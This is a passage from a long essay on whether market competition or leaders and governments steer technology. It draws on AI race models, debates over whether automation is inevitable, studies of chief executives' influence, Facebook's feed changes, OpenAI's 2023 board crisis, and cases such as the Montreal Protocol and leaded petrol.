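Later models change some of the assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and a careless team risks a setback that only it suffers. The more often the team ignores safety, the more likely the setback becomes. Caution can then be the selfish choice. For example, if cutting corners raised a team's chance of winning from 50% to 100% in the absence of a setback, it would benefit the team only if the chance of a setback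 were below 50%.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that teams ignoring safety will be exposed. In its model, teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but an exposed team earns nothing because customers reject its products. A careless team that moves twice as fast as a careful rival gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, and a one-in-four chance of exposure cancels that gain. Journalists, inspectors and employees who report abuses can therefore weaken selection pressure without a new law, if customers care about what they reveal.

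The conclusion that later work complicates most is that ignorance is safest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest because their teams choose once and make no agreement, but firms trying to keep to a slower pace need to see whether the other is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy could hinder agreements. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger when cooperation is hopeless, but it also makes cooperation harder to achieve.

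Racing tends to produce secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would also make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research and leave less time for it. It warns that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

There is less evidence about how competitors actually behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that competitors develop AI less safely when they fall behind. This fits the case in which weak teams gamble, but not the case with full information, where a team far behind gains nothing by cutting safety and the danger comes from a leader with a close rival. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a policy that restrained only the leading company would miss much of the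 risk.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

The best-known popular statement of the mechanism is by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who named the mechanism after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by giving up something they all value. Once one does so, the others must follow or lose their place to less scrupulous rivals. Alexander's examples include arms races and governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another.

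One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before the costs of waste and filters. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each makes $700. A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. But if every farmer does the same, the farms make nothing.

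Alexander recognised that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination can hold such competition back, but he doubted they would last. An authoritarian state, for example, might suppress competition at home and then lose to foreign rivals that had not. He put his hope in what he called a Gardener, an entity powerful enough to stop the competition and put human values first.

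Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that it would nearly be enough to assume that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. In the fish farm example, if a 95 per cent selfish farmer counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents lost by himself, a little goodwill prevents pollution only when the filter costs little to run. Switching it off costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off to save $300. He would leave it on if it cost $45. Selection can also reduce goodwill, since the farmer who cares least about the others has the most money to buy up their farms.

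Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people with bombs, made a similar argument about what he called self-propagating systems, such as companies and states, which tend to promote their own survival and growth. He claimed that systems that hold back for the sake of the distant future lose power to those that don't. He inferred from this that nobody can rationally direct a society's development, but that follows only if nothing can change what competition rewards.

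### Is the future of AI "already written"?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw a similar conclusion and welcome it. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

Part of their evidence is that different people have invented the same things independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. Civilisations that had no contact also developed similar techniques. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

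According to Barnett and colleagues, societies can do without a technology only if something else works nearly as well. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning is not a real exception, because it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They expect AI to bring such large gains that any country refusing it would quickly fall behind, and they conclude that full automation is inevitable.

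Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He observes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, so people can know of a technique without putting it to its obvious use. This counts against the idea that invention alone determines what a society does. It is weaker evidence against selection by competition, because the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, so no rival gained an advantage over them by using wheels.

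Drago's point about energy is stronger. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors paid for wind and solar power until they could compete on cost. So people can create the substitute that makes restraint practical. He hopes the same will happen with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. That is possible, but Barnett and colleagues argue that any tool that needs a person will eventually lose to a machine that doesn't, because a company can add as many machines as it can pay for. Drago would have to show that the person still adds something worth the cost.

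He also complains that nobody could refute the essay, because Barnett and colleagues can always say that a technology people gave up had offered no decisive advantage. Cloning is a good test of this, since one reader suggested in an online discussion of the essay that it would allow millions of copies of the greatest mathematicians, which sounds like an enormous advantage. Barnett and colleagues need a way to measure a technology's advantage before they know what happened to it, and the essay doesn't give one.

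The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, disputes a different assumption, that humanity must remain poorly coordinated. He accepts that it is poorly coordinated now but sees no reason this must continue. In terms of the selection example, the essay he criticizes assumes that no one will ever introduce a rule that alters the rewards. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that the world has fewer nuclear warheads than at the height of the Cold War, and that China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want it.

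Delay may also be valuable. One reader compared it to stopping a car by braking gently instead of driving it into a wall. Barnett replied in the same discussion that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of AI systems violently taking power, and that faster medical progress could save billions of lives. He may be right about either point, but both concern whether people should delay AI, not whether they can. If a few years' difference could save billions of lives, people who can choose the timing control something very important.

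Drago and Kulveit both suspect that the essay's authors are justifying their own business, and the essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago adds that people who really thought full automation was inevitable would not need to work for it. That objection is unfair, because the authors say openly that they want full automation sooner.

*Human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable but holds that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them. However, if competition determines what companies build, it may also limit how generously they or their governments can share the profits, since investors can move to places that tax them less. A society needs protection from competitive pressure both to choose what gets built and to share the profits.

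The historical cases support a narrower conclusion than the essay's. A single company or country will find it hard to permanently renounce a technology that gives its rivals a large and quick advantage. The cases don't show that all the competitors together could not restrain themselves. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* says people in AI companies reason that if they don't build human-level AI, someone less responsible will. Ford's chairman said much the same about SUVs. Each company that acts on this belief gives the others more reason to hold it.

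### What weakens selection

A monopoly faces no selection pressure from rivals, at least for a while. A new firm that starts with 1 per cent of the market will take about 92 years to catch up with the dominant firm if it grows 5 percentage points a year faster, and about nine years if it grows 50 points faster. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for a related reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

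But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes the pressure to race partly to the way firms discount the future and partly to the danger that each firm's speed creates for others. Both would still give a monopolist some reason to hurry. A monopolist would be able to steer, and it would have more power than any of the rivals it replaced, but monopoly would not give it a reason to steer where others want to go, and the public might have no way to make it use its power well.

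Regulation changes what companies gain from their choices while leaving them in competition, as American fuel-economy standards did for carmakers. A rule only has to remove the advantage of ignoring it, so a modest penalty may be enough when companies lose little by complying. If ignoring the rule would let a company grow 50 percentage points faster, the penalty has to be very large, and companies will have an equally large incentive to lobby against it or move abroad. Governments compete too, and a country that fears losing an industry may weaken its own rules.

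Treaties can limit this competitive pressure, and some have held for decades, but they are vulnerable when cheating takes a long time to discover. Suppose two countries start with equal capability and one secretly breaks their agreement for a year. If cheating adds 5 percentage points to its continuously compounded annual growth rate, it ends the year with about 51 per cent of their combined capability, which the other country can tolerate. If cheating adds 50 points, it ends with about 62 per cent, and the other country may not be willing to risk waiting a year to find out. Inspections therefore have to detect cheating sooner when a technology gives an advantage that grows faster.

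Slack is whatever an organisation has beyond what it needs to survive. A firm with high profits or large reserves can spend some of them on restraint and accept slower growth. If its growth trails its rivals' by 5 points, its slack may last for decades. Slack is the only one of these protections that a controller can use without anyone else's agreement, although a chief executive is seldom spending their own money and so needs the owners to be willing. It lasts only until rivals have competed the profits away.

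## How much corporate leaders command inside their own firms

A chief executive whose owners are willing to pay for restraint still has to get the company to carry it out. Suppose the head of a supermarket chain orders its shops to throw away half as much food. She depends on the people below her to report how much they waste, work out how to waste less, and then do it, and her order can fail at any of these steps. It can also fail if shareholders sell, customers shop elsewhere or good managers resign.

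### Who chooses the person in charge

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means asked who controlled large American companies. They defined control as the power to choose the board of directors. The largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1 per cent of it, and most other shareholders signed the voting forms that the management sent them. The managers therefore chose the board that was supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by their managers in this way.

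Their theory casts more doubt on owners' control than on executives', since managers who need not fear their shareholders have more freedom to steer the firm. Shareholders can still act together. In 2021 an investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares campaigned for a shift away from oil and won three board seats with the help of much larger funds. Yet two years later Exxon agreed to buy a large oil producer for about $60 billion.

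Berle and Means also described companies that a minority of shareholders controls through a legal device, such as shares with extra votes. The Ford family has about 40 per cent of the votes at Ford but owns a far smaller share of the stock. The chairman who regretted his SUVs was therefore harder to remove than most chairmen, so fear of his shareholders is a less likely explanation for his decision.

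### Bad news, experts and targets

Managers have reasons to soften bad news before passing it on. If each of four layers of management passes on 80 per cent of it, the chief executive hears about 41 per cent. Orders can weaken similarly on the way down. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967 by assuming that each layer carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intended. Executives can reduce these losses by bypassing the layers, for example by visiting shops or sending in auditors.

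Sometimes leaders receive information about the wrong thing. Winner, the theorist of reverse adaptation, describes the Institute for Defense Analyses' review of the American bombing of North Vietnam. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railway tracks that the bombs destroyed, but nobody had systematically connected those counts with North Vietnam's ability to keep fighting in the South. The review found that the bombing had not measurably reduced that ability by July 1966.

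The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that specialists had taken over corporate decisions. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he called them the technostructure, meaning everyone who brings specialised knowledge or experience to decisions made in groups. A new car needs engineers, stylists, accountants and market researchers, and no one person knows enough to judge all their work. An executive who overrules such a group is likely to make a mistake, so he usually approves what it proposes. Galbraith believed that the technostructure wanted the firm to make enough profit to keep shareholders quiet and, beyond that, to grow.

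He also conceded that executives decide who belongs to the groups. This gives them considerable power. The head of the supermarket chain may be unable to judge a forecast of bread sales, but she can replace a team that forecasts only sales with one that also forecasts waste.

She will probably also set a target, and shop managers can meet it without serving its purpose. They may order so little that the shelves are bare by four o'clock, or donate food on the day it expires and leave the charity to throw it away. Either way, the recorded waste falls. Wells Fargo's managers had the same problem with their count of new accounts.

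### Why organisations resist change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that leaders often make deep changes to large organisations. In 1977 they proposed that an industry changes mainly because some organisations die and new ones form. Existing organisations have money tied up in equipment and trained staff, and any reorganisation creates losers who will fight it.

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) argued that competition favours organisations that are slow to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did, and both depend on stable routines. An organisation that changes its core, which includes its stated goals and main technology, disrupts those routines and for a time becomes almost as fragile as a new one. A later study of about 1,000 Finnish newspapers supported this, finding that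 major changes raised the risk of closure at first and that the extra risk then faded.

The theory predicts that a chief executive can easily change a company's minor features but can change its core only at some risk to the company. Hannan and Freeman also treated inertia as relative, so an organisation counts as inert if it changes more slowly than its surroundings. A firm that needs three years to reorganise could be fast enough for the cement industry but far too slow for software.

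### Winner on the loss of agency

Winner thought that even the people at the top of very complex systems could lose the ability to act. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, had just ordered his army to mobilise when he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. Each of the 40 army corps needed 140 trains, and staff had spent a year working out the timetable.

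Historical evidence suggests that Germany could have halted the plan, as Winner acknowledges. The emperor didn't know enough to contradict his general, so for him the result was the same. But this is more a case of control passing to a specialist, which is Galbraith's point, than of control disappearing. The situation was also avoidable, because the general staff had updated a separate plan for a war in the east until 1913.

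Winner's account of responsibility is harder to answer. He writes that soldiers close to a massacre in Vietnam said they were following orders, while their superiors said they could not know what was happening in the field. A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not find where important decisions had been made. If nobody can trace a decision to a person, replacing the person in charge may not change it.

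### How much difference a chief executive makes

Rostcheck argues that organisations keep their character while their visible leaders come and go, and concludes that organisations, and generally not people, control society. If so, a company's results should depend little on who runs it. The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tested this in 1972 with 167 large American companies over 20 years. They split the variation in results among the calendar year, the industry, the company and its leaders. They analysed leaders last, crediting them only with variation the other factors had not explained. For profit margins, industry and company together accounted for about half of the variation and leaders for about 15 per cent.

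Many scholars read this as proof that leaders hardly matter. Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors had consistently shown that they do. The data had a weakness too. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, point out that few companies then used the title of chief executive, so Lieberson and O'Connor recorded a change of leader whenever the president or the chairman changed. Quigley and Hambrick identified the real heads of 1,015 companies and split the variation in their profit per dollar of sales:

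| Source of variation | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The share of variation attributed to chief executives quadrupled, while the share attributed to industry fell sharply. But the unexplained share also grew, and some of that noise may have been wrongly attributed to chief executives.

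Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the measured effect of chief executives on profits is chance. Chief executives in such samples serve for five or six years on average, so even if profits were random, a few good years would make some look gifted and a few bad ones would make others look incompetent. Fitza replaced real profits with random numbers and still found an effect of 13.3 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent in the real data. After allowing for the margin of error, he credited chief executives with only 3.9 per cent.

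Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and got 11 per cent from random numbers. That figure is predictable from their sample, which had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. The model therefore fitted 2,228 more averages than it needed for the companies alone. In random data, extra averages appear to explain a share of the variation roughly equal to their number divided by the number of observations, which here is 2,228/20,348, or 11 per cent.

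But this applies to data that are all noise, and only about half of the variation in real profits was unexplained. Chance should therefore inflate the real figure by roughly half as much, so Fitza subtracted too much. A standard correction for the extra averages reduced Quigley and Graffin's own estimate from 18 to 13 per cent. A different method, which allows for chief executives being grouped within companies and industries, gave 21.8 per cent for real profits and 0.1 per cent for random ones.

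Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that his conclusion holds under more realistic assumptions about chance. Luck can last for years, and random numbers drawn afresh each year don't reproduce this. For example, if a drug discovered under one chief executive earns money throughout the next one's tenure, the second will look skilful. The effect of chief executives is probably real, but nobody has settled whether it is nearer 4 per cent or 20.

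Even an exact figure would be weak evidence of how well chief executives can steer their firms. If the heads of all carmakers chose to build bigger SUVs and all the companies profited equally, the measured effect would be zero, even though each of them had made the choice. A chief executive who wrecks a company by accident adds as much to the effect as one who succeeds on purpose. These studies also compare only people boards were willing to appoint, so they cannot show what someone with very different aims would have achieved.

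### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts each user sees, would start to favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over professionally made videos and articles. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

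The new system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, and multiplied the points according to how the people were connected. An angry comment could therefore count for as much as a kind one. Users spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had said they would, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, which was what the business needed.

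Facebook's researchers soon reported side effects. In surveys that summer, many users said that their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50 to 80 per cent, and blamed the new ranking. Parties had an interest in blaming an algorithm rather than themselves, and many of the publishers who complained had lost traffic, so the researchers' own surveys and data are better evidence.

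They also proposed removing a boost for posts that the system expected to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. Early tests on civic and health topics showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it reduced engagement much. Another proposal, according to TIME, was to act against pages that built audiences by recycling posts. Those pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from pages but less than a fifth of page views. Staff told Zuckerberg that acting against them would not reduce logins or likes, and he appeared to discourage further research.

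Zuckerberg could have applied the first remedy more widely but would not. Facebook had already used it on some topics. He held a majority of the votes, so no shareholder could replace him for accepting a loss, and the company's revenue of $86 billion in 2020 gave it room to absorb one. In August 2021, with Zuckerberg still in charge, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to foresee how the 2018 change might backfire. That may excuse the original decision, but by 2020 the researchers had explained the problem to Zuckerberg.

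Zuckerberg declined to steer the content of the feed, but steering it might not have made users less hostile to one another. Facebook told CBS News that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and one large experiment offers some support for that claim. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds for three months. Those volunteers saw much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

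### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had unusually complete authority on paper. It ran a non-profit organisation that controlled the business, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that it did so because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Toner has also said that the directors had earlier learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

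OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned at once after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire both men and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman and had voted to remove him. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

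Sutskever testified in 2026 that without his reversal "the company would be destroyed" (Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026)). By then he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason to remember the reversal as necessary. But Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, also said the company would probably have fallen apart.

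The directors could have let that happen. The staff letter claimed the directors had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work at a company where the board had no authority. The board could dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, which was the outcome that mattered to it. Its power depended on employees who could leave together and had somewhere to go.

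A single failed attempt is weak evidence about what a better-prepared board could do. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair, found that the directors had acted in haste and without warning important stakeholders (OpenAI). Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that they had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company. They also gave staff little explanation that could have countered Altman's popularity. Toner thought that Murati had waited to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it. If Murati had publicly backed the decision, fewer people might have signed the staff letter.

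The case doesn't test whether a board could slow AI research. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the directors had wanted to be able to supervise the company and did not want to slow its work (Fortune, 2023).

### Founders who turned their companies round

Founders who control the votes have sometimes redirected whole companies. In 1927, when his family owned every share of the Ford Motor Company, Henry Ford ended production of the Model T, the only car the company had sold under its own name for most of two decades. He stopped making cars for about six months while his factories prepared for the Model A. But he acted under market pressure, because customers had been leaving for Chevrolet for years.

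In the early 1970s, Yvon Chouinard and his partner decided to phase out their company's main product before their customers had turned away from it. The company was the leading American maker of pitons, the steel spikes that climbers hammered into rock, and pitons brought in about 70 per cent of its sales. Chouinard saw that repeated hammering was ruining the cliffs, so the company promoted aluminium wedges that climbers could place by hand. The wedges soon sold faster than the company could make them. The firm and its market were small, and the substitute worked well, but Chouinard made the decision before he could know that it would.

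Zuckerberg did something similar on a far larger scale and against the wishes of investors. In October 2021 he renamed the company Meta and committed it to virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. The division responsible lost $13.7 billion in 2022, when the company's share price fell by almost two-thirds. One investor publicly urged him to limit the spending to $5 billion a year. He cut staff elsewhere, but the division's loss grew to $16.1 billion in 2023. Zuckerberg had the power to direct money and thousands of engineers towards his goal for years, but that did not make the public want to spend time in virtual worlds.

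## Technologies that were stopped or redirected

Governments have sometimes got rid of technologies that people already used or that were about to go on sale, which they could not have done if nobody could steer technology.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant. CFCs were cheap and stable, and as demand for cooling grew, manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

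*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* notes that some governments had phased out CFCs in spray cans by 1980. The United States banned most such uses in 1978. World production fell for several years and then rose again, because other uses and production in other countries kept growing. Governments acting alone could therefore reduce world production, but only temporarily.

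Governments phased out CFCs by acting together. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, at first agreeing only to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit by supplying the markets that others had left. Rich members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, which cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs were still legal.

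A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost of phasing out ozone-depleting substances at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, and the benefits at about twice that, even before counting health. Countries have now phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2022). The ozone layer responds more slowly because CFC-11, a major CFC, stays in the air for about 52 years. In 2026 the ozone hole over Antarctica was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* attributes to unusual winds. A scientist says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000.

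Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and scientists check the reports against air samples. These checks exposed a serious breach of the 2010 ban on CFC-11. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) summarises the evidence that somebody was making CFC-11 after the ban, and that eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the rise in emissions. China tightened enforcement after the findings came out in 2018, and emissions soon fell. But the monitoring stations do not cover the whole world. When emissions of a related gas, HCFC-141b, rose between 2017 and 2021, Western and colleagues could not find the source, because the regions they could measure produced only about 30 per cent of the total. The network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring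 network shrinks* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals) because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Feedstock use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Reimann (2026) estimates that 3.6 per cent escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

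### Leaded petrol

In 1921, years before he worked on CFCs, Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Carmakers could then build more powerful engines, and General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell the additive. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in 1924, but sales continued. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

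Each national government could restrict lead in petrol on its own. Doing so gave rival countries little advantage, and most of the benefit went to the country's own children. In the United States, most new cars from the 1975 model year onward had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so the government required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. In 1985 it ordered refiners to remove about 90 per cent of the lead remaining in leaded petrol. Officials estimated that this would cost about $600 million a year and bring benefits roughly ten times as large.

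Lead was easy to monitor because inspectors could test fuel at the pump and doctors could test blood. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in refiners' use of lead.

In 2002, when UNEP began a campaign with governments and companies to end the use of leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. The oil-industry association Ipieca says in *The global end of leaded petrol* that it was a founding member of the campaign. UNEP reports in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) that local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. Innospec, which made the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths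 a year. Most governments could have acted decades earlier, so the delay was mainly a failure to use power they already had.

### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the American government would help to develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed the year before to build Concorde, and officials feared that American manufacturers would lose their lead. The Federal Aviation Administration later forecast that airlines would buy about 500 of the aircraft by 1990. Boeing won the design contest at the end of 1966.

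Supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom that is heard on the ground along their path. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance by flying jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Economists doubted that the planned American supersonic airliner would be profitable, and some scientists feared it would damage the stratosphere. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end federal funding for the airliner.

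Congress could stop the airliner because Boeing would not pay to develop it. Stopping it meant writing off about $1 billion of public money, and several thousand people at Boeing lost their jobs. Nobody had to check compliance, because it would be very hard for a company to build an airliner in secret.

The country's rivals carried on and gained very little. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet equivalent carried passengers for about seven months. The United States could therefore withdraw safely, though partly because there was little to gain. Barnett and colleagues, who think that competition decides which technologies survive, could say that the airliner never offered a real advantage. But the senators who voted against it had an official forecast that it would. Regulators also banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, and the ban stood until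 President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

### Human reproductive cloning

Scientists near Edinburgh announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 reconstructed eggs. Cloning a person offered scientific fame and a possible market among infertile couples and bereaved parents, but no industry depended on it yet.

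President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning in January 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries passed bans. The United States never passed a federal law against it. Parliaments, research funders, medical regulators and journals each had a way to restrict the work. Stopping meant giving up very little, because nobody had built anything they would have to scrap.

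Compliance is hard to check, since a cloned child would look like any other. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human birth. A company called Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but never offered evidence. Checks on fertility medicine can also be weak. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and the authorities punished him only after the announcement. Anyone who wants credit for cloning a child would also have to disclose it, which may deter people more than inspections do.

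### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought such weapons unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. They also saw no reason to encourage a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

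The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors defected in 1989. Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

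Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 within about six years because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. Soviet officials hid their biological weapons laboratories for more than twice as long, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for weapons or vaccines. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose business and defence secrets.

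The Soviet Union's cheating did not defeat the United States or force it to resume its programme, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. But for most of its first two decades, the treaty failed to hold both rivals to the same rule.

### One country leaves nuclear power

Germany's government and electricity companies agreed in 2000 to close the companies' nuclear power stations gradually. A later government extended the stations' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in April 2023. Four companies owned nearly all the reactors, and anyone could see whether a reactor was running.

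Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's exit from nuclear power cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal-fired stations replaced much of the lost power. The government also paid the energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

Other countries did not follow Germany. China had 13 reactors in 2010 and more than 50 by 2023. Germany steered its own electricity supply, which electricity imports from its neighbours made easier, but it did not steer the nuclear industry worldwide. Whether the case is a success depends on which of these is taken as the goal. Many people who think that controllers can steer would also call Germany's decision a mistake. These views are compatible, because controllers can steer a system towards a bad outcome.

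### What a list of successes can prove

The research group AI Impacts collects cases like these. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. It has investigated three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments.
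- **Nuclear power.** Several countries have banned it or regulated it so heavily that few companies build it.
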